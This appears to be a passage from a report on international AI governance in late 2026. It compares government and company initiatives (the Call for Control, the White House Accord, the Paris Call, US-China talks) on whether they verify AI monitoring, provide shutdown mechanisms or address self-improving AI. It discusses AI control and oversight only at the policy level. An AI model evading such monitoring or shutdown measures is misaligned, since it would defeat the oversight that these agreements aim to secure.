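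### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the UN. It had 22 signatures at launch, most of them from heads of state or government, and remained open to others. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

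This is the closest any group of governments came to proposing an IAEA for AI, but they used only the verb "explore". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the next day António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The day after that, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards.

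Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. After Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump had decided to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that neither side said what would count as an incident or what it would have to report. Some compared the channel to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which was useful in later crises but did not verify anything.

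On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and report the results to an independent committee of its board (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditor therefore answers to the company, and no public authority has a right to see anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

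The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, had counted six governments and ten companies the day after the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both this text and Trump's accord.

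Developers who signed in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to their own judgement. They made a firmer promise to build mechanisms to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". That wording would cover an AI that is designing its successor, though it doesn't mention automated research. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, who are the most likely source of information about hidden research. CeSIA, one of the groups behind the civil-society statement on self-improvement, said that the declaration lacked teeth.

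Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

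| Initiative (2026) | Does it address self-improvement? | Does it create a power to verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | No | No, though it asks UN members to explore an institution that could |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Not in either government's account | No |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Not in its reported terms | No, companies hire their own auditors |
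| Paris Call, 9 November | Not by name, but it covers shutdown during internal use | No, it relies on national authorities and existing arrangements |
| Shenzhen talks, November | Not in the public accounts | No |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | Not in its reported terms | No, though it asks for independent oversight |

The demands to limit self-improvement came from outside these negotiations, in Türk's letter and campaigners' statements. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to halt the development of self-improving AI and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A single government with a large enough market could bar such companies without waiting for a treaty.

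*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they were not close to an agreement. Guterres's new deadline is ambitious by nuclear standards. The UN General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961, and governments did not produce one until July 1968.
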